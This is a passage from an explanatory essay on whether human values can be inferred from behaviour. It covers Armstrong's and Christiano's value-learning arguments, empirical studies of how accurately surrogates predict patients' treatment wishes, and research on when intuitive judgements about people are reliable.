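H and J reach similar conclusions about K. So does K, who applies the same equipment to $\check{h}_K$, a history that includes K's private deliberations. Armstrong claims this only for typical circumstances. He thinks the equipment for predicting behaviour evolved alongside the equipment for reading preferences, which would explain why reading people's preferences helps us predict their behaviour. On this account, the theorem and everyday experience are both right.

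*Humans interpreting humans* uses deliberately ordinary examples. A person who goes red, shouts at you and punches you is probably angry with you. A drunk person is worse at carrying out long-term plans. Someone close to you who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you. Most people, including the people described, agree with these judgements and can make them without a brain scan.

Observation alone can't establish what a person values, however much of it we have. In a poker example from the paper's appendix, Alice holds a full house and calls Bob's bet. Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens. Alice may want money and have worked out that he is unlikely to hold them, or she may want Bob, think from his confident play that he does hold them, and hope he wins. One hand can't distinguish these explanations. Armstrong says in *Figuring out what Alice wants* that a human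 observer could tell them apart by watching how Alice responds to Bob's flirting or to a glimpse of his cards. But the theorem still allows an Alice who wants Bob and acts like a money-lover in every situation she could ever face. We ignore that possibility because we assume, before we start watching, that no human being is like that.

### A stance, and a proposal

Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, goes further, arguing that a person's preferences are an interpretation, a stance that an observer takes towards them, rather than a fact about them like their height. He adapts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires because this helps us predict it. The purpose of Armstrong's preference stance is instead to work out what someone wants so that we can satisfy it. This stance feels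 natural because people instinctively take it towards each other and themselves. Armstrong argues that a superintelligent AI without this instinct could know all of social science, predict and manipulate people perfectly, and still conclude that they are fully rational, and that it "would not be wrong".

His practical proposal is much more hopeful. If people already share the missing assumptions, designers don't need to derive them from philosophy. They can add one assumption, that one person's model of another's preferences and rationality is evidence of what those are, and have the machine learn the rest from people. He describes value learning as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". If the machine learned how people interpret one another, rather than just one person's values, it could also apply the method to anybody.

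A reader of Armstrong's work objected that values are like the files on a computer. A physicist could simulate every particle in the machine without mentioning files, and Armstrong's proof could be reworded to show that computers have none. Yet files are real for ordinary purposes. We only need a rough rule linking them to something observable, such as that the files are what appears in the file viewer. For values, the reader suggested the rule that people's choices serve their values better than most alternatives would.

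The comparison is a fair reply to the idea that values are only a matter of the observer's opinion, since a description can depend on a convention and still be right or wrong once we have adopted it. But it doesn't remove the need for a convention, which is the subject of the theorem. The proposed rule would exclude the reading that Leo hates everything he does, but not the reading that he enjoys both the cake and the complaining. People also agree about what counts as a file, and engineers can look up the specification, but people might disagree about whether Leo's evening cake serves his values.

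A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* raised a more damaging objection. If Leo's preferences are impossible to identify from his behaviour, so is the method he uses to infer other people's preferences. An annotator's labels are also behaviour, so the theorem applies to them too. If she labels Leo's cake "a lapse", she may be sincere, careless or repeating what she thinks the researchers want to hear. Armstrong conceded that extracting people's assumptions is no easier than extracting their preferences, but he denied that either is impossible. Because the theorem covers only behaviour, he would look at the process that produces it. In the poker example, one possible program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. Another estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is *below* half. Both call in this hand, but anyone who can read the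 code can tell which Alice wants to win.

That works in theory because the programs label their variables. Brains don't, as Armstrong recognises, and the commenter predicted that most neuroscientists would say they couldn't do the same with brains within ten years. People also model other people's likes and dislikes, so a researcher would still have to decide which of the preferences in Leo's brain are his own. An easier way to end the regress is to take annotators' labels at face value, as developers largely do already. A machine trained this way has borrowed human judgement, along with any errors the annotators share.

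### Telling mistakes from values

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had earlier found a similar difficulty even after assuming away every practical obstacle. He imagined giving a machine unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, then asking it for any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He called this the "easy" goal inference problem and considered it wide open.

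Christiano thinks the hard part is modelling mistakes. A machine that only has to match an expert can copy the expert, and a more accurate model of the expert's behaviour is always better. To do better than the expert, the machine must know which parts of the behaviour to leave out. A perfectly accurate model of Leo would reproduce his whole evening, including the cake. The machine can improve on Leo only through its account of where he goes wrong, and predicting him accurately doesn't show whether that account is right. Christiano thinks simple accounts of error can work for a narrow task such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He doubts that describing all the ways people fall short would be any easier than describing human behaviour completely.

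A more modest goal might avoid some of these problems. One commenter suggested modelling only the mistakes that are relevant to catastrophic actions, since a machine can avoid disempowering people without knowing whether they would like a new city to resemble New York or Jakarta. That seems right, but someone still has to judge which mistakes those are.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to have a machine learn the mistakes from data. They simulated twelve kinds of agent moving around a small grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One agent planned perfectly, five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were versions of these that acted with random noise. A neural network learned how an agent planned and what its goals were. The researchers then measured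 how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the goals the network had inferred.

Because of the theorem, they couldn't do this without assumptions, so they assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. They then either gave the network the agent's rewards for some tasks, or assumed that agents are roughly competent and initialised the network to imitate a perfect planner.

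| What the method assumed | Share of available reward, averaged over the twelve agents |
|---|---|
| The agent plans perfectly | 67% |
| The agent plans well, with random noise | 80% |
| The agent is roughly competent, and the network learns its biases | 86% |
| The agent's rewards are known for some tasks, and the network learns its biases | 90% |
| The network learns both biases and rewards, with no assumption of competence | 3% |

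Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but only with help. The network that had no assumption of competence did almost as badly as the theorem allows. It inferred almost nothing about what the agent wanted, yet when the agent was the perfect planner, it predicted the agent's moves on new grids better than any other method, with 72% correct against 60–64% for most of the others. This result needs some caution because the network recovered the same 2.6% for all twelve agents, which suggests that something in the training may have failed as well.

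An exact planning program, used in place of the network, did the reverse when given the correct assumption that the agent planned perfectly. It recovered 98% of the reward but predicted only 26% of the moves, partly because several moves were often equally good. When the agent was unbiased but noisy, the same program recovered only 9% of the reward. Shah and colleagues used simple simulated agents because they needed to know the true rewards to check the answers, and nobody knows the true rewards for a real person.

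Bias can sometimes reveal what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a hole near two rewards of different sizes. A rational person avoids the hole wherever the larger reward is, so an observer can't tell from their path which reward is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads straight for the larger reward. An observer who knows that the person is an optimist can then tell which reward is larger, but one who believed the person was cautious, or liked holes, would draw a different conclusion from the same steps.

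### What recent work adds

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly clarified how much can be inferred from behaviour under each assumption. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) models how people divide payoffs with others in economic games, and claims that "the values behind a choice can be recovered from the choice itself", with calibrated uncertainty. This can be true without contradicting the theorem, though it sounds like a flat denial. The inference relies on a model of how the players reason and choose, which is the planner that Mindermann and Armstrong say must be supplied. In a small game with stated payoffs, a simple model of this kind may be close enough to the truth.

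Even a correct planner leaves some ambiguity. Suppose the machine knows that a person mostly takes better actions and sometimes slips. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), it can then recover the reward function only up to an adjustment of this kind:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $s'$ is the next one, $\gamma$ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, and $\Phi$ assigns any number we like to each situation. The person gains extra reward for reaching a situation and loses it on leaving, so no plan becomes more attractive than before. This ambiguity is far milder than the one in the theorem, because the adjusted rewards rank all plans in the same order as the original rewards, as long as the environment stays the same.

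Behaviour alone doesn't reveal a person's rewards, beliefs and patience all at once, so researchers fix some of these to estimate the others. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that economists and computer scientists handle this problem in different ways. Researchers may assume that people's beliefs about the world are accurate and work out what those people want. Or they may set a player's reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing and work out what the player believes. Each assumption is sensible in its setting, but researchers choose it before looking at the data.

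People who are still finding out what they like pose a further problem. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an observer who watches someone learn, and assumes only that the learner's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero. The observer can then identify the learner's favourite action in each situation, but can learn nothing general about how the other actions compare. If Leo settles on cake after trying everything on the menu, we know his favourite but not what to offer him if the cake runs out. Stronger conclusions need a stronger assumption, such as that he chooses better dishes more often, in proportion to how much better they are. The paper acknowledges that real people don't fit this assumption well, because they would need to know the exact value of every dish.

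Two papers question the assumption behind all these methods that there is a reward function to find. *The Specification Trap* argues that treating human values as a utility function is itself a normative commitment. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that developers have replaced values with preferences on the authority of economic theory, without much study of what human values are. If they are right, Mindermann and Armstrong made the machine's task easier than it really is by supposing that Leo has a single $R$.

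Human judgement is therefore hard to avoid. Someone has to supply assumptions about what people are like, and designers who choose "roughly competent" over "perfectly perverse" are using the same sense of people that a dinner guest uses to judge Leo. But the lack of a substitute for that sense doesn't show that it is accurate. According to Armstrong's equation, H, J and K reach similar conclusions about K. On his account, K uses the same mental equipment as H and J, so K's own view is not an independent check. If that equipment makes everyone take complaints about cake too seriously, then Leo, his friends and a machine trained on their answers will all agree that he should stop. The equation will hold even though they are wrong.

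Armstrong can reply that people's shared way of interpreting each other partly defines human values, so there is no further fact for it to get wrong. His commenter rejected this because people can be misinformed or muddled about what someone wants, and would say so after more thought. If values include what a person would endorse on reflection, the commenter is right, and the shared interpretation can be wrong about Leo even when he agrees with it.

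## How accurate are people about each other in everyday life?

People predict what others want better than chance, but not nearly as well as they believe, and knowing someone for years helps less than most people expect. Researchers can measure this accuracy only by asking people to predict someone's answers to questions, then comparing the predictions with that person's own answers, which is impossible in studies of cartoon aliens and fictional colleagues. Medical researchers have made many such comparisons because doctors act on these predictions. When patients become too ill to decide about their own treatment, doctors ask a surrogate, usually a close relative or someone the patient chose in advance, to make the decision the patient would have made.

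*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. The studies used 151 imaginary situations and included 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. In one situation, the patient has spent months in a coma after a stroke, breathes only with a machine, and is unlikely to wake up, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive the patient if their heart stops. Patients answered for themselves, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right 68% of the time.

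How the surrogate was selected made almost no difference. According to *Can surrogates really know patients' wishes?*, a news report on the review, accuracy was 69% for surrogates patients had chosen, 68% for those the law would appoint, and 63% for physicians. Only two of the studies tested whether discussing the patient's wishes beforehand helped. One found no change and the other found that accuracy fell slightly. The errors also had no consistent direction. Of the 12 studies that looked for one, three found that surrogates chose treatment the patient would have refused, one found the opposite, and eight found no clear pattern. Doctors therefore can't correct for the errors by leaning towards more treatment or less.

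### Which situations are hard

Accuracy ranged from about 58% to 70% depending on the type of scenario, according to Pallimed's *Accuracy of surrogate decision making* (2006), a blog post about the review. Wendler said in the news report that surrogates do best when a healthy person falls ill and treatment will almost certainly restore their health. If a healthy 50-year-old with pneumonia needs a respirator for a while, nearly everyone says yes. Surrogates do worse when the scenario involves a radical change in the patient's mental state, as with Alzheimer's disease. Wendler added that patients themselves are often unsure what they would want in that condition.

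Later research has found similar averages. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 articles, 26 of which examined surrogates' accuracy. Median accuracy was 71%. The middle half of the results lay between 64% and 75%, but the full range was 33% to 100%.

The individual studies don't show that dementia is always the hardest case. In Bravo's 2017 study of 235 pairs, surrogates were right 71% of the time about severe dementia but only 36% of the time about a stroke. Moorman's 2009 study of 2,750 pairs found 87% accuracy for a scenario with cognitive impairment and 74% for one with pain. But in Zettel-Watson's 2008 study of 249 couples, husbands' accuracy fell from 69% overall to 59% for an Alzheimer's scenario, while wives' fell from 74% to 70%. Accuracy was generally much lower in Dening's 2016 study of 60 pairs, at 51% for the patient's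 current health, 36% for severe stroke and coma, and 30% for cancer.

Some of this spread probably comes from how researchers asked the questions. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites an earlier review in which surrogates did better in extreme scenarios, when they had to choose an answer, and when researchers told them to decide as the patient would. Surrogates' scores also depend on how much patients agree with each other. If nearly every patient gives the same answer, a surrogate can score well without knowing anything about the particular patient.

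### What a score of 68% is worth

Whether 68% accuracy on yes-or-no questions shows that surrogates know the patient depends on how patients' answers split. If 80% of patients refuse a treatment, someone who had never met them could answer "no" every time and be right 80% of the time, so a surrogate who scored 68% would have done better by doing the same. If patients split evenly, guessing would be right only 50% of the time, and 68% would reflect real knowledge. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be 0.36.

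*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about four choices that a stroke patient might face, including whether to join a trial that assigns treatments at random. The table compares the surrogates' accuracy with that of always guessing the patients' most common answer to each question. The last row follows from the surrogates' overall average of 76.5%.

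| Choice | Surrogates | Guess at the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| A procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Joining a standard randomised trial or not | 74% | 78.5% |
| Joining an adaptive randomised trial or not | 49% | 58% |

The guesser is more accurate than the surrogates in every scenario, averaging 81%. The surrogates' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.18 in the first scenario to −0.02 in the last, so their predictions contained almost no information about the individual patient. In the second scenario, 19 patients wanted the clot-removal procedure. Only two of their surrogates predicted this, and nine other surrogates wrongly predicted that their patients wanted it.

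The comparison is a little unfair, because the guesser knows which answer was most common. Most people could have guessed this for the first scenario, but few could have for the last. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) avoids this problem by taking its rule from earlier surveys of the American public. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise don't. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates facing the same scenarios were right in 78.4%. Both figures are well above 68%, probably because the rule covered only familiar situations such as comas. The rule uses only the patient's medical condition, whereas more elaborate statistical predictors also use details such as age and religion.

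Surrogates may know something special about the patient even if they score the same as the rule. A wife might correctly predict her husband's unusual wish in one scenario but get an ordinary wish wrong in another, which would leave her score equal to the rule's. The stroke study suggests that correct predictions of unusual wishes are rare, at least for choices that couples seldom discuss.

Results were similar for couples in Switzerland. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 667 people aged 50 and over with their partners' predictions. Of the respondents, 94.6% would want to forgo life-prolonging treatment if doctors thought them unlikely to regain the capacity to decide, but only 81.3% of partners predicted the answer correctly. About 10% of partners said they had no idea, and 8.4% gave the wrong answer. Across this and two other questions about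 treatment, partners averaged 1.9 right out of 3. They would have averaged about 2.2 by giving the most common answer to each question.

### Imagining and asking

The usual advice for understanding someone better is to imagine their perspective. Eyal, Steffel and Epley tested this advice in 25 experiments in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018). They first described some of the tests to 336 people online, and 68% expected participants who tried to adopt the other person's perspective to do better than those given no special instructions.

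Telling people to imagine another person's perspective didn't make their judgements of that person more accurate overall. In the first 15 experiments, participants tried to read emotions from strangers' faces or postures, tell real smiles from fake ones, or spot lies. Those told to imagine the other person's perspective were slower and slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The next nine experiments covered more ordinary judgements, such as which films a new acquaintance would like or which activities a romantic partner enjoys. The instruction made predictions slightly worse on one measure of accuracy and had no reliable effect on two others. Participants given the instruction did better in a few individual experiments, including one with fake smiles, but they did worse in two others that used the same fake-smile test.

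Eyal and colleagues also told some people to rely on their intuition. This made them less accurate at reading emotions from faces than people given no instructions, and made no significant difference to how well they spotted fake smiles. The comparison is weak evidence about whether intuition works better than careful reasoning, since people given no instructions were probably using intuition already. But it does suggest that telling people to trust their intuition won't make them more accurate.

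Imagining another viewpoint did make people less self-centred. In one task, a girl puts her violin away and leaves, and her sister moves it. People who tried to take the girl's perspective were less likely to expect her to look in the new place, which she didn't know about. Being less self-centred improves accuracy when two people are known to differ. When they are alike, assuming that the other person thinks as you do works well, and doing so less can make predictions worse. Eyal and colleagues cite an experiment by Stephen Hoch (1987) in which married couples would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had assumed they agreed about everything.

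Suppose a husband and wife would give the same answer to 16 out of 20 yes-or-no questions. If he predicts her answers by assuming she always agrees with him, he gets 16 right. If he tries to guess where they differ, he may spot two of the four differences but also imagine four that don't exist, and he then gets only 14 right. Even if he knows that they disagree on some questions, predicting specific disagreements improves his score only if more than half of those predictions are right.

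The simplest way to find out what someone thinks is to ask them. The final experiment involved 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One member of each couple predicted, on a seven-point scale, how far the other would agree with 20 statements, such as one about wanting to spend a year in London or Paris. Some predictors used whatever strategy they liked. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view, and others first spent five minutes asking their partner about all the statements or about half of them.

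| What the predictor did first | Exact matches out of 20 | Average error, in scale points | Exact matches the predictor claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.9 | 1.46 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 1.71 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements | 6.4–7.4 | 1.15–1.21 | 13.5–14.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 0.88 | 14.8 |

Picking numbers at random would give about 2.9 exact matches. Partners who had lived together for years and received no help got only two more. But exact matching is a strict test, and their average error was only about one and a half points.

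Asking unsurprisingly helped, because the test measured the same opinions that the partner had just expressed. Predictors who asked about half the statements improved on that half, but on the rest they did no better than people who hadn't asked anything. The statements came from a survey whose items were deliberately unrelated, so one answer gave little clue to another. In a conversation about connected topics, asking about some might well help people predict opinions on others.

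This may explain why prior discussion didn't help surrogates in the 2006 review. Wendler suspected that such conversations are too general to cover real cases. A patient who says "I don't want to be a burden" has given little guidance about a feeding tube. Some other studies are less discouraging. According to Clayton and colleagues, Sulmasy's 1998 study of 300 pairs found that the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had spoken to the surrogate about end-of-life care in detail. People who have such detailed conversations may differ in other ways from those who don't, so this result doesn't prove that the conversation was responsible. In Matheis-Kraft's 1997 study of 60 pairs, surrogates did better after hearing the patient discuss values with a researcher. But in Moorman's 2008 study of 2,750 pairs, discussion made surrogates less uncertain without reducing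 their errors.

### Confidence is a poor guide

The predictors knew little about their own accuracy, as the last column of the table shows. On average, they thought they had matched 13.7 of their partner's 20 answers exactly, but they had matched 6.2. The correlation between estimated and actual matches was 0.15, too small to distinguish from zero in this sample. People who had just asked about every statement were no surer of their predictions than people who hadn't asked about any. In *Through a looking glass, darkly*, Epley and Eyal (2019) conclude that people largely can't tell when they are using an effective method of reading someone else's mind, and so they expect people to undervalue asking.

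Familiarity seems to raise confidence much more than accuracy. In an earlier experiment by Eyal and colleagues, people predicted 21 opinions of either their romantic partner or a stranger they had just met. Without special instructions, they matched on average 4.6 of the partner's answers and 3.4 of the stranger's, but believed they had matched 13.4 and 8.3. They did know their partners better, since their predictions correlated with the partner's answers at 0.33 and with the stranger's at only 0.07. But this knowledge added only about one match, while their estimates rose by about five.

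Some of this overconfidence may come from the scoring. Someone who predicts a 6 when the answer is a 5 may reasonably feel that she got it right, even if the researchers asked her to count only exact matches. The Swiss study has a more forgiving measure, which counts "important" and "very important" as the same answer, but respondents were still often overconfident. More than 80% said they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, yet 42% of these people were wrong about whether their partner considered it important to choose where to die.

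Confidence was some guide to accuracy in that study. Respondents who said they knew their partner's medical wishes very well scored about half a point higher, out of three, than those who said they knew them badly or not at all. But *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, a study of African-American dialysis patients, reports that surrogates and patients agreed about the goals of care in only 35% of cases, and that agreement had little to do with how confident the surrogates were. People who feel sure are at best somewhat more likely to be right than people who don't, and both may be wrong quite often.

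### Do the targets know what they want?

All these scores measure accuracy against the target's own answer, but people's answers can change with the wording of the question. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker and colleagues asked people to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. More people live for five years after surgery, but some die during or soon after the operation. When the researchers described the results as numbers of people who would survive, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when they described the same results as numbers who would die.

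Psychologists say people *construct* preferences like these, meaning they work them out when someone asks rather than looking them up in memory. A father might choose surgery if his doctor talks about survival but not if the doctor talks about deaths. His daughter, acting as his surrogate, might know him extremely well and still be unable to predict his answer without knowing how the doctor will put the question.

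Unstable answers also limit the score that any judge could reach. Suppose each patient has a usual answer to every question but gives the opposite one time in ten, depending on mood or wording. A patient asked the same question twice will then give the same answer only 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), and a surrogate who knows every patient's usual answer will be right 90% of the time. A score of 68% should therefore be compared with a maximum somewhat below 100%. But instability doesn't explain why surrogates do worse than guessing the most common answer, because the guesser has to predict the same unstable answers.

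The judge and the target may also picture the same situation differently. In Volandes's 2009 study, included in Clayton and colleagues' review, all the surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia correctly predicted their own patient's wishes, compared with a third of those who heard only a verbal description. The study had just 14 pairs, so the exact figures are unreliable. But some surrogates who seem to misjudge a patient's values may only have misunderstood the disease.

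Apparent contradictions in what people want also need careful interpretation, because the preferences may apply to different circumstances. A healthy 60-year-old can sensibly want resuscitation in their current health but refuse life-prolonging treatment when recovery is unlikely. Meier and colleagues' survey asked about resuscitation and life-prolonging treatment under these different conditions, but they call this combination of answers inconsistent and suggest that it may confuse surrogates.

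People can be wrong about their future feelings as well. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked American academics how happy they would be in the years after a decision on whether to give them a permanent post. They expected a refusal to make them much less happy, but academics who had been refused some years before were about as happy as those who had got the post. Suppose a friend had told an applicant that he would get over a refusal. Judged by what he said he wanted, she misjudged how much the post mattered to him, but she predicted his later feelings better than he did. Researchers who study surrogates can't check predictions against later feelings in this way, because a patient in a permanent coma will never report how satisfied they are.

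### The case for surrogates

If a patient has no settled preference, a surrogate who fails to predict one hasn't made a mistake. Many people have never thought about whether they would want treatment after a stroke that left them with a modest chance of recovery. When a researcher asks, they hesitate and then choose an answer, and a surrogate who predicted a different one is marked wrong, even if she understands the patient's values well. On this view, surrogates might look inaccurate mostly because patients in the studies have to state preferences they don't really have.

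This defence is reasonable in the hard cases Wendler described, where patients doubt their own answers. It is less convincing when patients have a clear opinion and the surrogate misses it, as with the one in five Swiss partners who couldn't say that their partner would refuse hopeless treatment. It also changes the surrogate's job, because if there is no preference to predict, she has to make her own decision, guided by what she knows of the patient. *Reconceptualizing the Experience of Surrogate Decision Making* (2009) distinguishes surrogates who report a patient's wishes from those who make genuine decisions. The percentage of correct predictions is a fair test only of surrogates who report a patient's wishes.

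Surrogates often weigh other things alongside the patient's wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2020) found that people believed they should respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. The researchers suggest that a surrogate who understands what the patient wants can still choose differently because the two differ in how much risk they will accept. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a survey in which 78% of surrogates, mainly white, educated American women, gave more weight to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. Such a surrogate may knowingly choose something the patient would have refused.

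Many patients also care about who decides. Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014), in *Surrogate Decision Making*, asked 618 people online and 50 in retirement homes to rank six ways of making a medical decision for someone who couldn't. Some imagined being the patient and others imagined being a relative. Both groups most wanted a surrogate chosen by the patient, followed by a family discussion or a family vote. A physician, a relative appointed by law and a statistical rule came last. The researchers then tested 253 members of 64 families on 24 medical scenarios. The ways of choosing a surrogate or combining the family's views did not differ much in accuracy, so a patient could have the decision-maker they preferred without losing much accuracy.

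In a Johns Hopkins study mentioned in the news report on the 2006 review, some patients wanted surrogates to follow their instructions closely, while others wanted their family to do whatever seemed best at the time. For a patient in the second group, the most important preference is that a particular person should decide, so a daughter who chooses differently than he would have hasn't gone against his wishes. But this defence depends on his trust in her and doesn't show that she knows what he wants, so it can't be extended to a stranger he never chose.

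### Why everyday life gets by

Even if couples know little about each other's opinions, they can live together, partly because the predictions they need in daily life are easier than those in the experiments. They mostly need to know whether the other person is hungry, tired or annoyed, not whether their partner would score a 5 or a 6 on a statement about old-fashioned tastes. They can rely on familiar clues, such as a yawn or a slammed door, and they have seen the same person in the same situation many times. Much of what they predict is also like the case of the healthy 50-year-old with pneumonia, where nearly everyone wants the same thing.

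Another reason is that people can object when someone guesses wrong about them. Suppose a host guesses a hundred times what her guests would like and is wrong 32 times, the same error rate as the surrogates. If guests speak up about three of every four mistakes, only eight go uncorrected, so they get what they want 92% of the time. She can also ask when she isn't sure, and remember the answer for next time. An observer who saw only the outcomes would greatly overestimate how well she had guessed.

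The mistakes that remain are usually minor and easy to correct. A host who serves tea to a guest who wanted coffee can make another cup, and a disappointing birthday present can go back to the shop. When errors are this small, making a quick guess and correcting it is often more sensible than investigating every preference first. A surrogate deciding whether to withdraw a ventilator can't rely on correction, because the patient can't object and nobody can reverse a death.

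People can correct their wrong guesses about what others want only if others are willing to complain, and politeness often stops them. Guests drink tea they don't want and thank the host for it, so she counts a wrong guess as a right one. This may be part of why people become so confident about those they know well. For example, a woman whose husband pretends every Christmas to love the jumper she gives him has years of misleading evidence that she knows his taste.

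## Do these judgements still work in unfamiliar situations?

People's intuitive judgements about what others want are probably less reliable in less familiar situations, although some simple ones hold up even in cases nobody has met before. A designer guessing what people will want from a technology that doesn't exist yet lacks the familiar clues and quick corrections that help a host judge what her guests want. How far to trust the designer's guess depends on how people develop good intuitions.

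The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, approached this question from opposite directions and were surprised to agree. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as certain about each new candidate. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, ran through it in their heads and acted on it successfully. Other researchers in his tradition studied nurses who could tell that newborn babies in intensive care were developing dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't at first explain how they knew, but detailed interviews identified the signs they were using. A few of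 these were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who had worked only with adults might have had equally strong hunches about the babies and been wrong.

Kahneman and Klein describe skilled intuition as recognition: a cue in the situation calls up what the expert has learned from earlier cases. This works only if the situation contains cues that reliably go with whatever the expert is judging, and if the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. A burning building usually shows some signs before it collapses, so an experienced fire commander's unease is worth heeding. A share price already reflects what the public knows about a company, so a trader has very little basis for a hunch about next year's price.

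People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he spread the disease himself, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

The psychologist Joshua Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, draws two similar conditions from research on how animals and machines learn. First, learners need experience with cases that represent the ones they will face later. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean will probably manage in the Mediterranean, but may be useless on a frozen lake in Manitoba. Second, the rewards and punishments learners receive have to match what they value. Greene imagines a rat that gets quick, consistent but misleading feedback from every meal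 because its favourite food contains a slow poison it can't detect.

### Dinner, dementia and a device that changes desires

The table applies all four conditions to three judgements. For judgements of another person's values, Greene's second condition means that the judge should feel rewarded when that person gets what they value.

| Condition | What a friend wants for dinner | What a stranger would want in dementia | What people would want from a technology that can alter their desires |
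|---|---|---|---|
| Valid cues | Strong: her past orders, her face as she reads the menu | Weak: age, religion, perhaps a remark to a nurse | Unclear: present wants may not predict later ones |
| Feedback | Within the hour, though politeness can blur it | Rare: the patient often can't say | None beforehand, unreliable afterwards |
| Representative cases | Many dinners, often with the same friend | Few for most people, many for an experienced carer | None, though mood-altering drugs are a partial parallel |
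| Signals that match the target's values | Mostly: a good meal pleases both | Doubtful: a decision may feel right because it relieves the family | Doubtful: the technology may itself produce the satisfaction |

Predicting what someone would like for dinner meets all four conditions fairly well, but predicting what care they would want if they had dementia meets them badly. Even relatives, who have much better cues than a stranger, often predict these wishes less accurately than wishes about ordinary illness. A video of the condition may give them some of the experience they lack, as it seemed to do in Volandes's small study of surrogates.

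Nobody can film life with a technology that doesn't exist, and feedback after its release might be worse than none. Suppose a company sells a device that makes people content with whatever they happen to be doing. Customers report that they love it. They would say this whether the device had given them something they had always wanted or had stopped them wanting anything else. Like the typhoid doctor, the company would have produced the evidence that it was right through its own actions.

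People who lack relevant experience rarely notice that they have no basis for their judgement, because an answer comes to mind anyway. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a final-year student who could read fluently at the age of four. When people guess her average grade, most think of one about as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only loosely related. They have answered an easier question instead. Someone who wonders what a stranger with dementia would want may likewise answer how she would feel if she woke up tomorrow unable to recognise her children. But the stranger's condition has probably developed over years, and he may no longer see it as she does.

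According to Kahneman and Klein, people can't tell sound intuitions from unsound ones by how they feel. They think experts are better at noticing that a situation is unusual than at noticing that an intuition is unsound. A good physician may sense that a case fits no familiar category and begin a deliberate search for the diagnosis. A designer might likewise realise that he has never worked on a device like this one, even if his hunch about its users feels as solid as usual.

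### Moral intuitions and judgements about people

Greene had made the argument more forcefully in 2014, in a principle about moral problems whose steps Lott (2016) sets out in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*. Greene argues that automatic responses work well only when trial and error has shaped them, whether our own, as when we learn to fear a hot stove, or that of our ancestors or culture. An unfamiliar problem is one for which all this experience is inadequate. It would therefore be a "cognitive miracle" if we had reliably good moral instincts about such problems, so Greene advises relying less on automatic emotional responses to them and more on conscious reasoning.

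Moral intuitions of this kind differ from judgements about what another person values. In one of Greene's standard examples, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. It is easy to judge that the man would almost certainly prefer not to be pushed, but knowing this doesn't settle the moral question of whether pushing him would be right.

Someone can also be excellent at reading people and use the skill for unjust ends. The philosopher Peter Railton imagines a defence lawyer who senses that her cold, meticulous style is losing the jury, speaks from the heart instead, and wins. In Greene's version of the story, the prosecutor reads the jurors even better than she does. He plays on their racial prejudice, and they convict an innocent man.

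The claim that intuition depends on experience also applies to judgements about people, because it comes from general research on learning and isn't specific to ethics. Greene's larger conclusion, that his principle favours consequentialism (the view that only the consequences of an action make it right or wrong), is irrelevant to judgements such as whether Anna prefers the far café.

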